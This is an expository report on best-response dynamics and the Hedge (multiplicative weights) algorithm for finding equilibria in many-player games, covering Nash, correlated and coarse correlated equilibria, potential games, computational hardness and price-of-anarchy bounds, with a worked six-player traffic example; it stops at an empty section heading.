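# Best-response dynamics and Hedge (multiplicative weights) as ways to find equilibria in many-player games

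## The two procedures and the equilibria they look for

Best-response dynamics and Hedge are iterative procedures for finding an equilibrium of a game, a way of playing in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In best-response dynamics, a player switches to the action with the highest payoff against the other players' current actions. In Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, each player assigns a probability to every action and in each round shifts some probability towards actions that have done well. Economists and computer scientists use both procedures to model how people, firms or programs adapt to one another, and as algorithms for games too large to solve by hand.

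Best-response dynamics can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium, the strictest kind of equilibrium, which some games lack. Hedge's general guarantee is for a much looser kind, the coarse correlated equilibrium, which every finite game has.

### Games, and an example with six players

In a finite game, each of n players picks one action from a finite list. For simplicity, we assume every list has k actions. There are then kⁿ possible joint actions a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and player i receives the payoff uᵢ(a). We write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except i, so uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) is what player i would get from action b if the others kept their actions. Many authors use costs, which are negated payoffs, and this reverses the inequalities below.

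Our running example is a game in which six players each send one unit of traffic over link A or link B. When x players use a link, each of them has a cost of x on link A or 2x on link B. Each player's cost is therefore 6 if all six choose A and 12 if all six choose B. There are 2⁶ = 64 joint actions, but a player's cost depends only on which link they choose and how many players use it.

Suppose four players are on A and two are on B, and everyone pays 4. A player who moved from A to B would be the third user there and pay 6, and a player who moved from B to A would be the fifth user there and pay 5, so nobody wants to move.

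### Kinds of equilibrium

That split is a pure Nash equilibrium, a joint action in which every player's action is a best reply to the others, so that uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(a) for every player i and every alternative action b. The link game has exactly fifteen pure Nash equilibria, one for each choice of the two players who take B. Rock-paper-scissors has none.

Allowing players to randomise repairs this. A mixed strategy xᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's actions. Players draw independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product x₁(a₁) × … × xₙ(aₙ), and uᵢ(x) denotes the expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of mixed strategies from which no player gains in expectation by deviating alone, and an ε-Nash equilibrium tolerates gains of up to ε:

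uᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x) + ε for every player i and action b.

Only deviations to single actions need to be tested, because the payoff of a mixed deviation is an average of the payoffs of its actions. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. Besides its fifteen pure equilibria, the link game has an equilibrium in which each of the six players chooses A with probability 11/15. Each player's expected cost is then 14/3, about 4.67, on either link, which is worse for everyone than the pure equilibria. Here ε is an absolute amount of payoff, whereas Roughgarden (2013), in lecture notes for a Stanford course on algorithmic game theory, uses it in routing games for a fraction of the player's current cost.

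Independence is the next thing to relax. In a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a joint action from a publicly known distribution μ and tells each player only that player's own part. Following the advice has to be a best reply given what the advice reveals about the others:

E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) | aᵢ] ≤ E[uᵢ(a) | aᵢ] for every player i, every action aᵢ that μ may recommend and every alternative b.

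A traffic light is the textbook case. A driver who sees green can infer that the cross traffic sees red, and so drives on.

In the link game, the mediator could choose three players on each link with probability 1/3, or five on A and one on B with probability 2/3, and then assign the players to those places at random. Neither split is a Nash equilibrium, so some player would want to move after seeing the whole draw. But players who know only their own assignment do better by following it. A player sent to B has an expected cost of 4.4 there and 4.8 on A, while a player sent to A has an expected cost of about 4.54 there and 4.92 on B. Everyone therefore follows the mediator, and the average cost is 4.5.

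A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed in 1978, asks for less again. Players must decide whether to accept the draw before they learn any part of it, and the only alternative is to commit to one fixed action:

E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(a)] for every player i and action b.

Adding ε to the right-hand side gives an ε-CCE. When each player has two actions, as in the link game, coarse correlated equilibria and correlated equilibria are the same. Committing to A changes a player's action only when the draw would have been B, so it is the same deviation as switching to A on hearing B.

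Correlated equilibria and CCEs can differ only when some player has at least three actions. Kandasamy's *General Sum Games* gives a two-player example with three actions, which we can call out, push and yield. If either player picks out, both get 0. If both push, each loses 100. If one pushes and the other yields, the pusher gets 10 and the yielder gets −1. If both yield, each gets −1. Suppose a fair coin decides who pushes and who yields. Each player then averages 4.5. A player who ignored the coin while the other followed it would average 0 by always playing out, −1 by always yielding and −45 by always pushing, so the coin is a CCE. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to yield would do better to play out and get 0.

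Every pure Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE. None of these inclusions holds in reverse for all games.

### Potential, cooperative and general-sum games

The performance of both procedures depends heavily on how the players' payoffs are related. In a general-sum game, the payoffs can be related in any way or not at all. A cooperative, or identical-interest, game is the other extreme, in which u₁ = u₂ = … = uₙ and all players want the same outcome.

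Potential games lie close to the cooperative end. In such a game a single function Φ of the joint action, the potential, changes by exactly the payoff change of whichever player deviates:

Φ(b, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

As Kandasamy points out, this amounts to splitting each player's payoff into the potential plus a term that depends only on what the others do. The player cannot influence that second term, so replacing every player's payoff with Φ gives a cooperative game with the same best replies and the same equilibria of every kind above. The players' welfare may differ greatly between the two games, since the dropped terms can be large.

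Robert Rosenthal found in 1973 that games of traffic over shared links have a potential, and what it is. For each link, add up its cost at load 1, at load 2, and so on up to the actual load; then add the links together. For x players on A and y on B this comes to

Φ = (1 + 2 + … + x) + (2 + 4 + … + 2y).

This is a potential in cost form. It falls when a player's move lowers that player's cost, because a move from A to B removes the last term of A's sum, which is the player's old cost, and adds a term to B's sum, which is the player's new cost.

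| Players on A | Players on B | Cost to each on A | Cost to each on B | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | – | 21 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 23 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 31 |
| 0 | 6 | – | 12 | 42 |

When one of five players on A moves to B, for example, that player's cost drops from 5 to 4 and the potential drops from 17 to 16. The potential is lowest at the equilibrium split. It differs from the total cost to all players, which is 24 at that split.

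Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned the idea into a general theory in 1996. Games of this shared-resource type are called congestion games. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) states the theorem that every congestion game is a potential game and every finite potential game can be rewritten as a congestion game.

An ordinal potential is a looser notion that is also useful. It must change in the same direction as the deviator's payoff, but not necessarily by the same amount. Roth (2017), in *When do Best Response Dynamics Converge?*, gives the example of players who place jobs of different sizes on identical machines, where each player's cost is the load of the machine they chose. When a player moves, half the sum of the squared loads changes by the player's job size times their change in cost, so the two changes have the same sign but can differ in size. Below, "potential game" means the exact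 kind unless the word "ordinal" appears.

### Best-response dynamics

1. Start from any joint action a.
2. Look for a player whose action is not a best reply to the others' current actions. If there is none, stop.
3. Let one such player i switch to an action b with the largest uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ). Everyone else stays put.
4. Return to step 2.

If best-response dynamics stops, it has found a pure Nash equilibrium, because it stops only when no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Whether it stops depends on the game.

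The mover needs to know k numbers, the payoffs of each available action against the others' current actions. In the link game, it is enough to know how many of the other five players are on A. A is the best reply if at most three are there, and B is the best reply if four or five are. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs or remember earlier rounds. The procedure doesn't specify who moves when several players could improve. Players might take turns, a random draw might decide, or the player with the most to gain might go first, and the choice can affect the speed considerably.

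In the simultaneous version, all players compute their best replies to the same joint action and switch together. The slides *Algorithmic game theory (2025)*, from a course at the University of Pisa, present it as an algorithmic restatement of Antoine Augustin Cournot's idea, from 1838, of two rival producers each adjusting output to the other's. They break ties by having a player keep the current action if it is already a best reply. When six players are on A, a player who switches alone to B pays 2, but if all six make the same calculation and switch at once, they pay 12.

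Roughgarden uses the term "best-response dynamics" even when the mover may take any improving action, not just a best one, and notes that others call this "better-response dynamics". Kandasamy calls this looser version "repeated play dynamics". In this report, "best-response dynamics" means that the mover always takes a best action.

### Hedge

Every player runs the following steps in parallel for T rounds. The step size η > 0 sets how much one round's payoffs change the probabilities.

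1. Give each of the k actions the weight 1, so that each starts with probability 1/k.
2. In round t, play the mixed strategy pₜ in which each action's probability is its share of the total weight.
3. Observe the payoff vector vₜ, whose entry vₜ(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the mixed strategies the other players used in this round.
4. Multiply the weight of each action a by exp(η vₜ(a)).
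5. Divide by the total weight to get the next round's probabilities, and return to step 2.

In one line, the update is

pₜ₊₁(a) = pₜ(a) · exp(η vₜ(a)) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ is the sum of the numerators over all k actions. With a constant step size one can skip the intermediate rounds altogether and compute the probabilities from the running totals Vₜ(a) = v₁(a) + … + vₜ(a): the probability of a in round t + 1 is proportional to exp(η Vₜ(a)).

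In the link game, each of the six players starts by choosing A or B with probability 0.5. On average, 2.5 of each player's five opponents choose A, so A has an expected cost of 3.5 and B of 7. With η = 0.1, the weights become exp(−0.35) ≈ 0.705 and exp(−0.7) ≈ 0.497, and the probability of A rises to about 0.587, then to about 0.639 after the next round. A best-responding player with the same information would have chosen A with certainty in the first update.

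Like a best-responding player, a Hedge player takes in k numbers per round and doesn't need to know other players' payoffs. These numbers are generally harder to compute for Hedge, because each is an average over everything the other n − 1 players might do. In another common variant, the players draw actions at random, and vₜ(a) is the payoff action a would have earned against the actions drawn.

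Adding the same constant to all entries of a payoff vector leaves Hedge's probabilities unchanged, but multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying η by ten. Most theorems therefore assume payoffs between 0 and 1. Costs in the link game run from 1 to 12, so η = 0.1 there corresponds to η = 1.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is a rather large step.

Some authors write the update differently. Roughgarden multiplies weights by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the cost, which is the rule above with η = ln(1/(1 − ε)). Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, multiplies them by (1 + ε) raised to the power of the payoff divided by the largest possible payoff h, which makes η = ln(1 + ε)/h. In both, ε is a step size and is unrelated to the tolerance of an ε-equilibrium.

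Hedge did not start out as a method for games. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published a rule of this type in 1994 for combining the predictions of several experts. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, adapted it to the broader problem of dividing resources among a set of options when nothing is known about how the options will perform. The yardstick in that line of work is regret, the gap between what a player earned over T rounds and what the best single action would have earned:

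Regret = max over b of [v₁(b) + … + v_T(b)] − [v₁(p₁) + … + v_T(p_T)],

where vₜ(pₜ) is the expected payoff of the mixture the player used in round t. Some authors divide this by T and call the result regret as well. Swap regret sets a harder comparison. It measures the loss against the best rule of the form "whenever I played a, play φ(a) instead", with a possibly different replacement for each action.

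Hedge randomises because no deterministic rule can guarantee regret below one half per round. Hartline shows this with an adversary who knows the rule and gives a payoff of 0 to the action it is about to choose and 1 to every other action. The rule earns nothing, but it cannot choose every action more than half the time, so over T rounds at least one fixed action would have earned T/2 or more.

Regret also connects a single player's learning to equilibrium. A run of Hedge produces a sequence of mixed strategies, and either the last iterate or average play can be taken as the result. The last iterate is the set of strategies in the final round. Average play is the distribution over joint actions that results from picking one of the T rounds at random and using the players' strategies from that round. A player's regret divided by T equals the most that player could gain by committing to one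 fixed action while the others follow average play, and in a CCE no player can gain from such a deviation.

Averaging joint play differs from averaging each player's strategy separately. If all six players choose A in one round and B in the next, average joint play puts probability one half on "all on A" and one half on "all on B". Averaging each player's strategy separately makes each player's choice an independent coin flip, and six such flips produce one of those two outcomes with probability only 1/32.

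### Fictitious play, between the two

Hedge with a huge step size is fictitious play, not best-response dynamics. George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951, and Julia Robinson analysed it the same year. In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the whole history of the others' play by choosing the action with the largest running total Vₜ(a). Researchers in online learning call this rule follow the leader.

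A second way of writing Hedge makes the connection plain. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, treat it as the solution of a small optimisation problem. The next mixed strategy p is the one that maximises

Σ p(a) Vₜ(a) + H(p)/η,

where the sum runs over the k actions and H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) is the entropy of p, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The first term rewards actions with a good record and the second rewards spreading out. Since entropy never exceeds ln k, the second term is worth at most (ln k)/η. As η grows without bound it vanishes, and what is left is to put all the probability on the action with the best total.

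The link game shows how this differs from replying only to the latest round. Suppose all six players start on A and then move simultaneously, with one group using best responses and another using fictitious play.

- In round 1, with everyone on A, staying costs a player 6 and B would have cost 2. Both procedures go to B.
- In round 2, with everyone on B, staying costs 12 and A would have cost 1. The totals are now 7 for A and 14 for B, and both procedures go back to A.
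- In round 3 everyone is on A again, at 6 against 2. Best-response dynamics looks at this round alone and returns to B. The totals, though, are 13 for A and 16 for B, so fictitious play stays on A.

Given the same totals, Hedge would choose A with probability 0.57 at η = 0.1 and 0.95 at η = 1, and almost certainly at η = 10. Hedge gives round 2 the same weight as round 3 at every step size.

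## What each kind of equilibrium guarantees and how to check for it

When best-response dynamics stops, it outputs one pure joint action, which is a list of n choices. Hedge outputs average play, a distribution whose description requires the mixed strategies of all n players in all T rounds. To play it, the players need a shared random signal so that they all use their strategies from the same round. A user who needs only one draw can pick a round at random beforehand and run Hedge only up to that round.

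Users often stop either procedure early, so it helps to be able to measure how far the output is from equilibrium.

### Computing the gaps

The Nash gap of a pure joint action a takes four steps.

1. For each player i, compute the current payoff uᵢ(a).
2. Compute uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) for every other action b, with everyone else's action fixed.
3. Subtract the current payoff from the largest of these k numbers, the current payoff included.
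4. Take the largest result over all players.

Computing the Nash gap of a joint action takes nk payoff evaluations for n players with k actions each, although the game has kⁿ joint actions. In the link game with five players on A and one on B, a player on A has a cost of 5 and would have a cost of 4 on B, while the player on B has a cost of 2 and would have a cost of 6 on A. The most any player can gain by switching is 1, so the Nash gap is 1. Costs in that game span 11 units, so the gap is about 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. Gaps from different games are comparable only after such rescaling.

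The CCE gap of average play uses numbers that Hedge has already computed.

1. For each player, average the expected payoffs vₜ(pₜ) over the T rounds.
2. For each action b, average vₜ(b) over the same rounds.
3. Subtract the first average from the largest of the k averages in step 2.
4. Take the largest result over all players.

You only need to keep k + 1 running totals per player. Step 3 gives the player's regret divided by T, which *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) calls the maximal regret. After two rounds of Hedge in the link game with η = 0.1, each player's average loss is 5.05 per round, and it would have been 3.72 if the player had always chosen A. The CCE gap is 1.33, so two rounds are far too few.

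A CCE gap can be negative, unlike a Nash gap, which is always at least zero because the current action is among those tested. For example, the coin in the push-and-yield game from the previous section has a CCE gap of 0 − 4.5 = −4.5. A distribution is an exact CCE whenever its CCE gap is zero or less.

Testing for a correlated equilibrium requires k² totals per player, one for each pair of recommended and replacement actions. The corresponding gap is the largest swap regret divided by T.

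### Why multiplying out the averages fails

Averaging each player's strategy over the rounds and letting the players draw independently does not, in general, produce a Nash equilibrium. This is equivalent to having each player pick their own random round and play their strategy from it, instead of all sharing one round.

Suppose average play in the link game puts probability 1/15 on each of the fifteen pure equilibria. Everyone always pays 4. Committing to A would cost 4.33 on average and committing to B 5.33, so this is a CCE with a gap of −0.33. Each player's own average strategy is to choose A with probability 2/3. If the players now draw independently from these strategies, the expected costs of A and B are still 4.33 and 5.33, but each player's expected cost rises from 4 to 4.67 because the players no longer always split four and two. A player would save 0.33 by always choosing A, so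 the product of the average strategies is not a Nash equilibrium, even though every outcome in the average was one.

With two players, the payoff from a fixed action depends only on the opponent's average strategy, so replacing the joint distribution of play with the product of the players' average strategies changes only the payoffs from not deviating. With three or more players, this replacement can also change the payoffs from fixed actions, because the actions of a player's opponents may have been correlated.

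Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because the average strategies in any CCE form a Nash equilibrium, as Viossat and Zapechelnyuk point out. If the players draw independently from these strategies instead of following the CCE, their payoffs still sum to zero and the payoff from each fixed action stays the same. The sum of the two players' best gains from switching to a fixed action therefore doesn't change, and in a CCE that sum is at most zero. With independent draws, neither player's best gain can be negative, so both must be zero.

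A CCE in which the players draw their actions independently is a Nash equilibrium in any game. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to show that if every player's regret per round goes to zero and every player's strategy converges, the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. When a run of Hedge converges, the Nash gap of the last iterate is therefore worth computing as well as the CCE gap of average play.

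### How weak a CCE can be

Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6. In its only Nash equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random, and each has an expected payoff of −2. If a fair coin instead decides which player shows scissors and which shows paper, each player averages 0. Against an opponent who follows the coin, a player would average 0 by always playing rock, −3.5 by always playing paper and −2.5 by always playing scissors. No fixed choice beats following the coin, so the coin flip produces a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

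The coin is an odd equilibrium, because a player told to show paper knows that the opponent will show scissors and could win with rock, yet neither player ever plays rock. If the players instead randomized independently with the same average frequencies, each would play paper or scissors with equal probability and get −3 on average, while switching to rock would get 0. But the coin gives both players a higher expected payoff than the Nash equilibrium, because it avoids ties.

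Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a CCE can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. Take a two-player game with actions A and B, in which both players get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Add an inferior copy of each action, A⁻ and B⁻, which counts as the original for matching but lowers its user's payoff by 0.1. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether both players play A⁻ or both play B⁻. Each player then gets 0.9. A player who committed to A or to B instead would match only half the time and get 0.5 on average. This distribution of play is therefore a CCE with a gap of −0.4, and it remains a CCE for any penalty up to 0.5.

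To profit, a player would have to switch from A⁻ to A when the coin selects A⁻, and from B⁻ to B when it selects B⁻. A CCE can leave such deviations profitable, but a correlated equilibrium can't, so it never puts weight on a strictly dominated action. Even when all players have identical interests, a CCE can put weight on actions that would be eliminated by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give an example with three actions per player in which this deletion leaves a single outcome, yet a CCE spreads its weight evenly over three outcomes.

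These examples limit what we can conclude from a small CCE gap. They don't show that Hedge would end up at such distributions. In fact, Hedge drives the probability of strictly dominated actions toward zero, as the section on Hedge in games of conflicting interests explains.

### Why people settle for a CCE

In a game with n players and k actions each, a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a probability distribution over the kⁿ joint actions that satisfies nk linear inequalities, one for each player and fixed action. Linear programming can therefore find a CCE in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. No comparably fast method is known for Nash equilibria, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding one is PPAD-complete even with two players.

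PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution because every path with a start must also have an end. The input is a short description of a huge graph of separate directed paths and cycles, plus the start of one path, and the task is to find any other endpoint. Following the path works but can take exponentially many steps. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding Nash equilibria would give one for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists.

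The exact statement depends on the number of players and the precision.

- With two players and rational payoffs, finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended the hardness to ε-Nash equilibria when ε shrinks polynomially as k grows.
- With two players and a fixed ε, an algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta takes time of order k raised to a multiple of ln k. That is slower than polynomial but far from exponential.
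- With three or more players, exact equilibria can require irrational probabilities, so the PPAD results concern approximate ones. Aviad Rubinstein proved hardness for some fixed ε in games with many players and only two actions each.

These are all worst-case results, so they don't show how often hard games come up, and best-response dynamics does find pure equilibria in many randomly drawn games. But Hartline argues that if no centralised algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game, then players who learn by simple rules can't either.

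A second group of results holds regardless of computing time. A procedure is uncoupled if no player's adjustments depend on the other players' payoff functions. Both best-response dynamics and Hedge are uncoupled. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that uncoupled dynamics cannot guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. Their theorem assumes the following:

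- Time is continuous, and each player's mixed strategy moves in a direction that depends only on everyone's current mixed strategies and that player's own payoff function.
- The rule is deterministic and continuously differentiable, and has no memory beyond the current strategies.
- In every game of the family considered, play must converge to the unique equilibrium from every starting point, and the equilibrium must be stable in the linear approximation around it.

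No rule can meet all these requirements, even if it only has to work for games close to one particular three-player game with two actions per player. The replicator dynamic, which is the continuous-time limit of Hedge, is uncoupled and smooth, so it must fail the convergence requirement in at least one of these games. The theorem doesn't apply to best-response dynamics because it jumps between actions, but best-response dynamics stops only at pure equilibria.

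Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that uncoupled players who randomise and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one. These rules amount to random search, though. Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that, in the worst case, uncoupled players need exponentially many rounds in n to reach a Nash equilibrium.

Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove proved a different impossibility theorem in 2023. They showed that for some games, no deterministic dynamics that map current mixed strategies continuously to later ones can meet two conditions. Every Nash equilibrium must be a resting point, and play must not keep returning to any other point, even when arbitrarily small disturbances push it along. The theorem covers both discrete and continuous time, and it doesn't assume uncoupledness, so players may know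 everyone's payoffs. Without the first condition, a rule that jumped from everywhere to one precomputed equilibrium would qualify. The games in the exact version of the theorem are degenerate, and a slight change to their payoffs could remove the obstacle. For approximate equilibria with a small enough ε, they proved a similar result for a set of games with positive volume, so that result isn't confined to degenerate games.

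### What equilibria cost

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. The usual measure of this is the price of anarchy, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any joint action. In the link game, the lowest total cost is 24. All fifteen pure equilibria have this cost, so the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 1. The equilibrium in which everyone chooses A with probability 11/15 has an expected total cost of 28, which is 7/6 of the optimum.

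Because CCEs include all the other equilibria, their price of anarchy is at least as high. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that for many games one short argument bounds the price for all four kinds at once. Write cᵢ(a) for player i's cost, C(a) for the sum over players and a* for the cheapest joint action. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with λ > 0 and μ < 1, if

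Σᵢ cᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(a*) + μ C(a) for all joint actions a and a*.

On the left, each player in turn moves alone from a to their part of a*, and the resulting costs are added up. The condition limits how much the others' failure to move can spoil these switches. If a is a pure Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by such a switch, and therefore

C(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ(a) ≤ Σᵢ cᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(a*) + μ C(a).

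Moving μ C(a) to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives C(a) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(a*).

The equilibrium condition enters only once, to rule out a switch to a*ᵢ. That action is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on a, and it is exactly the sort of deviation from which nobody gains in a CCE. Taking expectations over a CCE in each step therefore gives the same bound on its expected cost. The argument also works for a finite run of Hedge, or of any other procedure. If player i has regret Rᵢ after T rounds, then

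average total cost ≤ [λ C(a*) + (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/T] / (1 − μ).

A CCE gap of ε adds at most nε/(1 − μ) to the bound, even if play never converges.

For congestion games with affine costs, where a link with load x costs each user αx + β for some constants α, β ≥ 0, the values λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 work. They come from an inequality that George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias found for non-negative integers y and z:

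y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Here z is a link's current load and y is its load in the optimum. If one of the y players who use the link in the optimum switched to it while everyone else stayed put, that player would find at most z + 1 users there. Multiplying the inequality by α, adding the constant costs and summing over links gives smoothness. The price of anarchy is then at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. Some affine congestion games reach this value even at pure equilibria, so the worst-case guarantee for the whole class is the same for CCEs as for pure Nash equilibria.

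Roughgarden also covers approximate equilibria with a relative tolerance r, in which no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of 1 + r. For affine costs the bound becomes 5(1 + r)/(2 − r) for r < 2, or about 2.9 at r = 0.1. (The paper's worked example prints 5 − 5r in the numerator, which doesn't follow from its own theorem.)

In narrower classes of games, pure equilibria can have better guarantees. When every player uses one of several parallel links with affine costs, as in the link game, the price of anarchy is 4/3 for pure equilibria and higher for mixed ones. A smoothness proof would apply to both, so it cannot establish the 4/3 bound for pure equilibria. In many network formation games, where a deviation might disconnect the network at infinite cost, smoothness fails and the worst CCE is strictly worse than the worst pure equilibrium.

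A small change to the definition of smoothness sometimes gives a stronger guarantee. Anshelevich, Postl and Wexler (2018), in *Assignment Games with Conflicts*, use semi-smoothness, which compares each player's payoff with what they would get from a single mixed strategy instead of from their part of a*. In the Max-Cut game, each player is a node in a graph who picks one of two sides and earns 1 for every neighbour on the other side. Ordinary smoothness guarantees only a third of the best total payoff. But a player who picks a side by coin flip earns half their number of neighbours in expectation, whatever the others do, so every CCE achieves at least half of the best total payoff.

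The same argument shows that no CCE of the link game has a total expected cost above 28. Suppose one player deviates to choosing A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, while the others keep their actions. Adding up the deviator's expected cost over the six possible deviators gives 28 for each of the 64 joint actions. In a CCE, no player can lower their expected cost by deviating this way, so the total is at most 28. The mixed equilibrium has a total expected cost of exactly 28, so the bound is tight.

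According to *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023), if a smoothness argument proves that a game's equilibria are fully efficient, then a family of no-regret algorithms can approach Nash equilibria in that game.

### The cost of best-response dynamics before it stops

Best-response dynamics stops only at a pure equilibrium, so any bound on pure equilibria applies once it stops. But it may cycle forever, and even in potential games it can take exponentially many moves, so the states it passes through matter too. There is no general bound for these states like the one for low-regret play. Roughgarden reports that Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta found smooth games in which best-response dynamics visits only states with 1/n of the optimal welfare, whereas low-regret players would average at least about half.

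In smooth potential games the outlook is better, provided that the right players move. Suppose the player with the most to gain always moves first, and the potential Φ is positive and never exceeds the total cost, as in congestion games. Roughgarden proves that, for any slack δ > 0, all but

O( n / (δ(1 − μ)) · log(Φ(a⁰)/Φ_min) )

of the visited states cost at most λ/((1 − μ)(1 − δ)) times the optimum, where a⁰ is the starting state and Φ_min the lowest potential. In a state that violates this bound, the players' combined gain from switching to their parts of a* must be large. The largest single gain is at least 1/n of the combined gain, and the potential falls by at least that much. It can't do so many times before reaching its minimum. Choosing the mover at random gives a similar bound with high probability.

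High-cost states can also come later in the run, because a move that helps the mover can raise the total cost. With affine costs, however, the total cost is always between one and two times the potential, and the potential never rises. So after the first state within the bound, the total cost never exceeds twice its value at that state.

If an adversary chooses the order of moves, exact best responses can do much worse. In *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues constructed a congestion game with linear costs in which the total cost is still at least of order √n / log n times the optimum after exponentially many moves. Every player gets regular turns, but whenever a high-cost player gets a turn, about √n others have just moved onto the low-cost resource that this player would otherwise have taken.

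If players move only when they can cut their own cost by more than a fixed percentage, then any order of moves that gives everyone a turn within a set number of steps leads to low-cost play. All but polynomially many of the states reached have a cost at most slightly more than 2.5 times the optimum. Play may still be exponentially many moves from an equilibrium.

The starting point also matters when players have time for only a few moves. Christodoulou, Mirrokni and Sidiropoulos, in *Convergence and Approximation in Potential Games*, studied congestion games with linear costs in which each player moves once per pass. After one pass from an arbitrary start, the cost can be of order n times the optimum, and no constant number of passes guarantees a cost within a constant factor of the optimum. If the players join an empty system one at a time, each choosing a best response to those already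 there, the cost after one pass is at most about 4.24 times the optimum. A designer who can choose the start should therefore begin with no players assigned.

Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced sink equilibria in 2005 for games in which best-response dynamics may never stop. They are defined on a graph with an arrow from each joint action to every joint action that a single best response can lead to. A sink equilibrium is a set of joint actions that can all reach one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves. A pure Nash equilibrium in which no player has an equally good alternative is a sink with one member. In rock-paper-scissors, the only sink consists of the six outcomes without a tie, which the players cycle through in a fixed order. If the player who moves is chosen at random, play in any finite game eventually enters a sink and stays there. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta therefore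 replaced the price of anarchy with the price of sinking, which is the long-run average cost within the worst sink divided by the optimal cost. They also proved that in congestion games with linear costs, random best responses reach states within a constant factor of the optimum in expected polynomial time, even when players differ in how much traffic they send.

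## Best-response dynamics in cooperative and potential games

In a finite potential game, best-response dynamics always stops. Each move raises the mover's payoff, and so raises the potential Φ by the same amount. Since Φ only increases, none of the kⁿ joint actions can repeat, so the process must end. It can end only where no player gains by moving alone, so every finite potential game has a pure Nash equilibrium. The argument also works with an ordinal potential, or with players who take any improving action.

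The link game uses costs, so its potential falls. Suppose all six players start on A, where Φ = 21.

1. One player moves to B, and that player's cost drops from 6 to 2. Φ drops by 4, to 17.
2. A second player moves to B, and that player's cost drops from 5 to 4. Φ drops by 1, to 16.
3. The players have reached the four–two equilibrium split, so the dynamics stops.

If all six players start on B, the potential falls from 42 to 31, 23, 18 and then 16. No run takes more than four moves, because every improving move brings the number of players on A one closer to four.

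The proof gives little information about how quickly the dynamics converge in larger games. A hundred players with two actions each have about 10³⁰ joint actions, and nothing so far rules out a run that visits a large share of them.

### A bound for approximate equilibria

A much better bound is available if players ignore small gains. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and players move only when they gain more than ε.

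The highest and lowest values of the potential Φ then differ by at most n. We can get from the joint action with the lowest potential to the one with the highest by switching the players' actions one at a time. This takes at most n switches, and each changes the switching player's payoff, and therefore Φ, by at most 1. Every move in the run raises Φ by more than ε, so there are at most n/ε moves. With 100 players and ε = 0.01, that is at most 10,000 moves, however many actions each player has. When the run stops, no player can gain more than ε by switching, so the result is a pure ε-Nash equilibrium.

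In a cooperative game, the potential is the common payoff, which varies by at most 1, so the bound drops to 1/ε moves, or 100 in the example, for any number of players. Replacing the payoffs of a potential game with Φ doesn't lower the bound in the same way, because the new common payoff can vary by as much as n.

An ordinal potential doesn't give this bound, because the potential may barely change when the mover gains a lot. In the game of jobs on identical machines from the first section, a move changes the potential by the job's size times the change in cost. If the costs lie between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives a bound of W/(ε w) moves, where W is the total size of the jobs and w is the size of the smallest, so even one tiny job makes the bound very large.

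If players also move for small gains, but the player with the most to gain always moves, at most n/ε of the joint actions in the run have a Nash gap above ε. The run may last much longer than n/ε steps, but all the other joint actions in it are ε-equilibria.

### Exact equilibria can be exponentially far away

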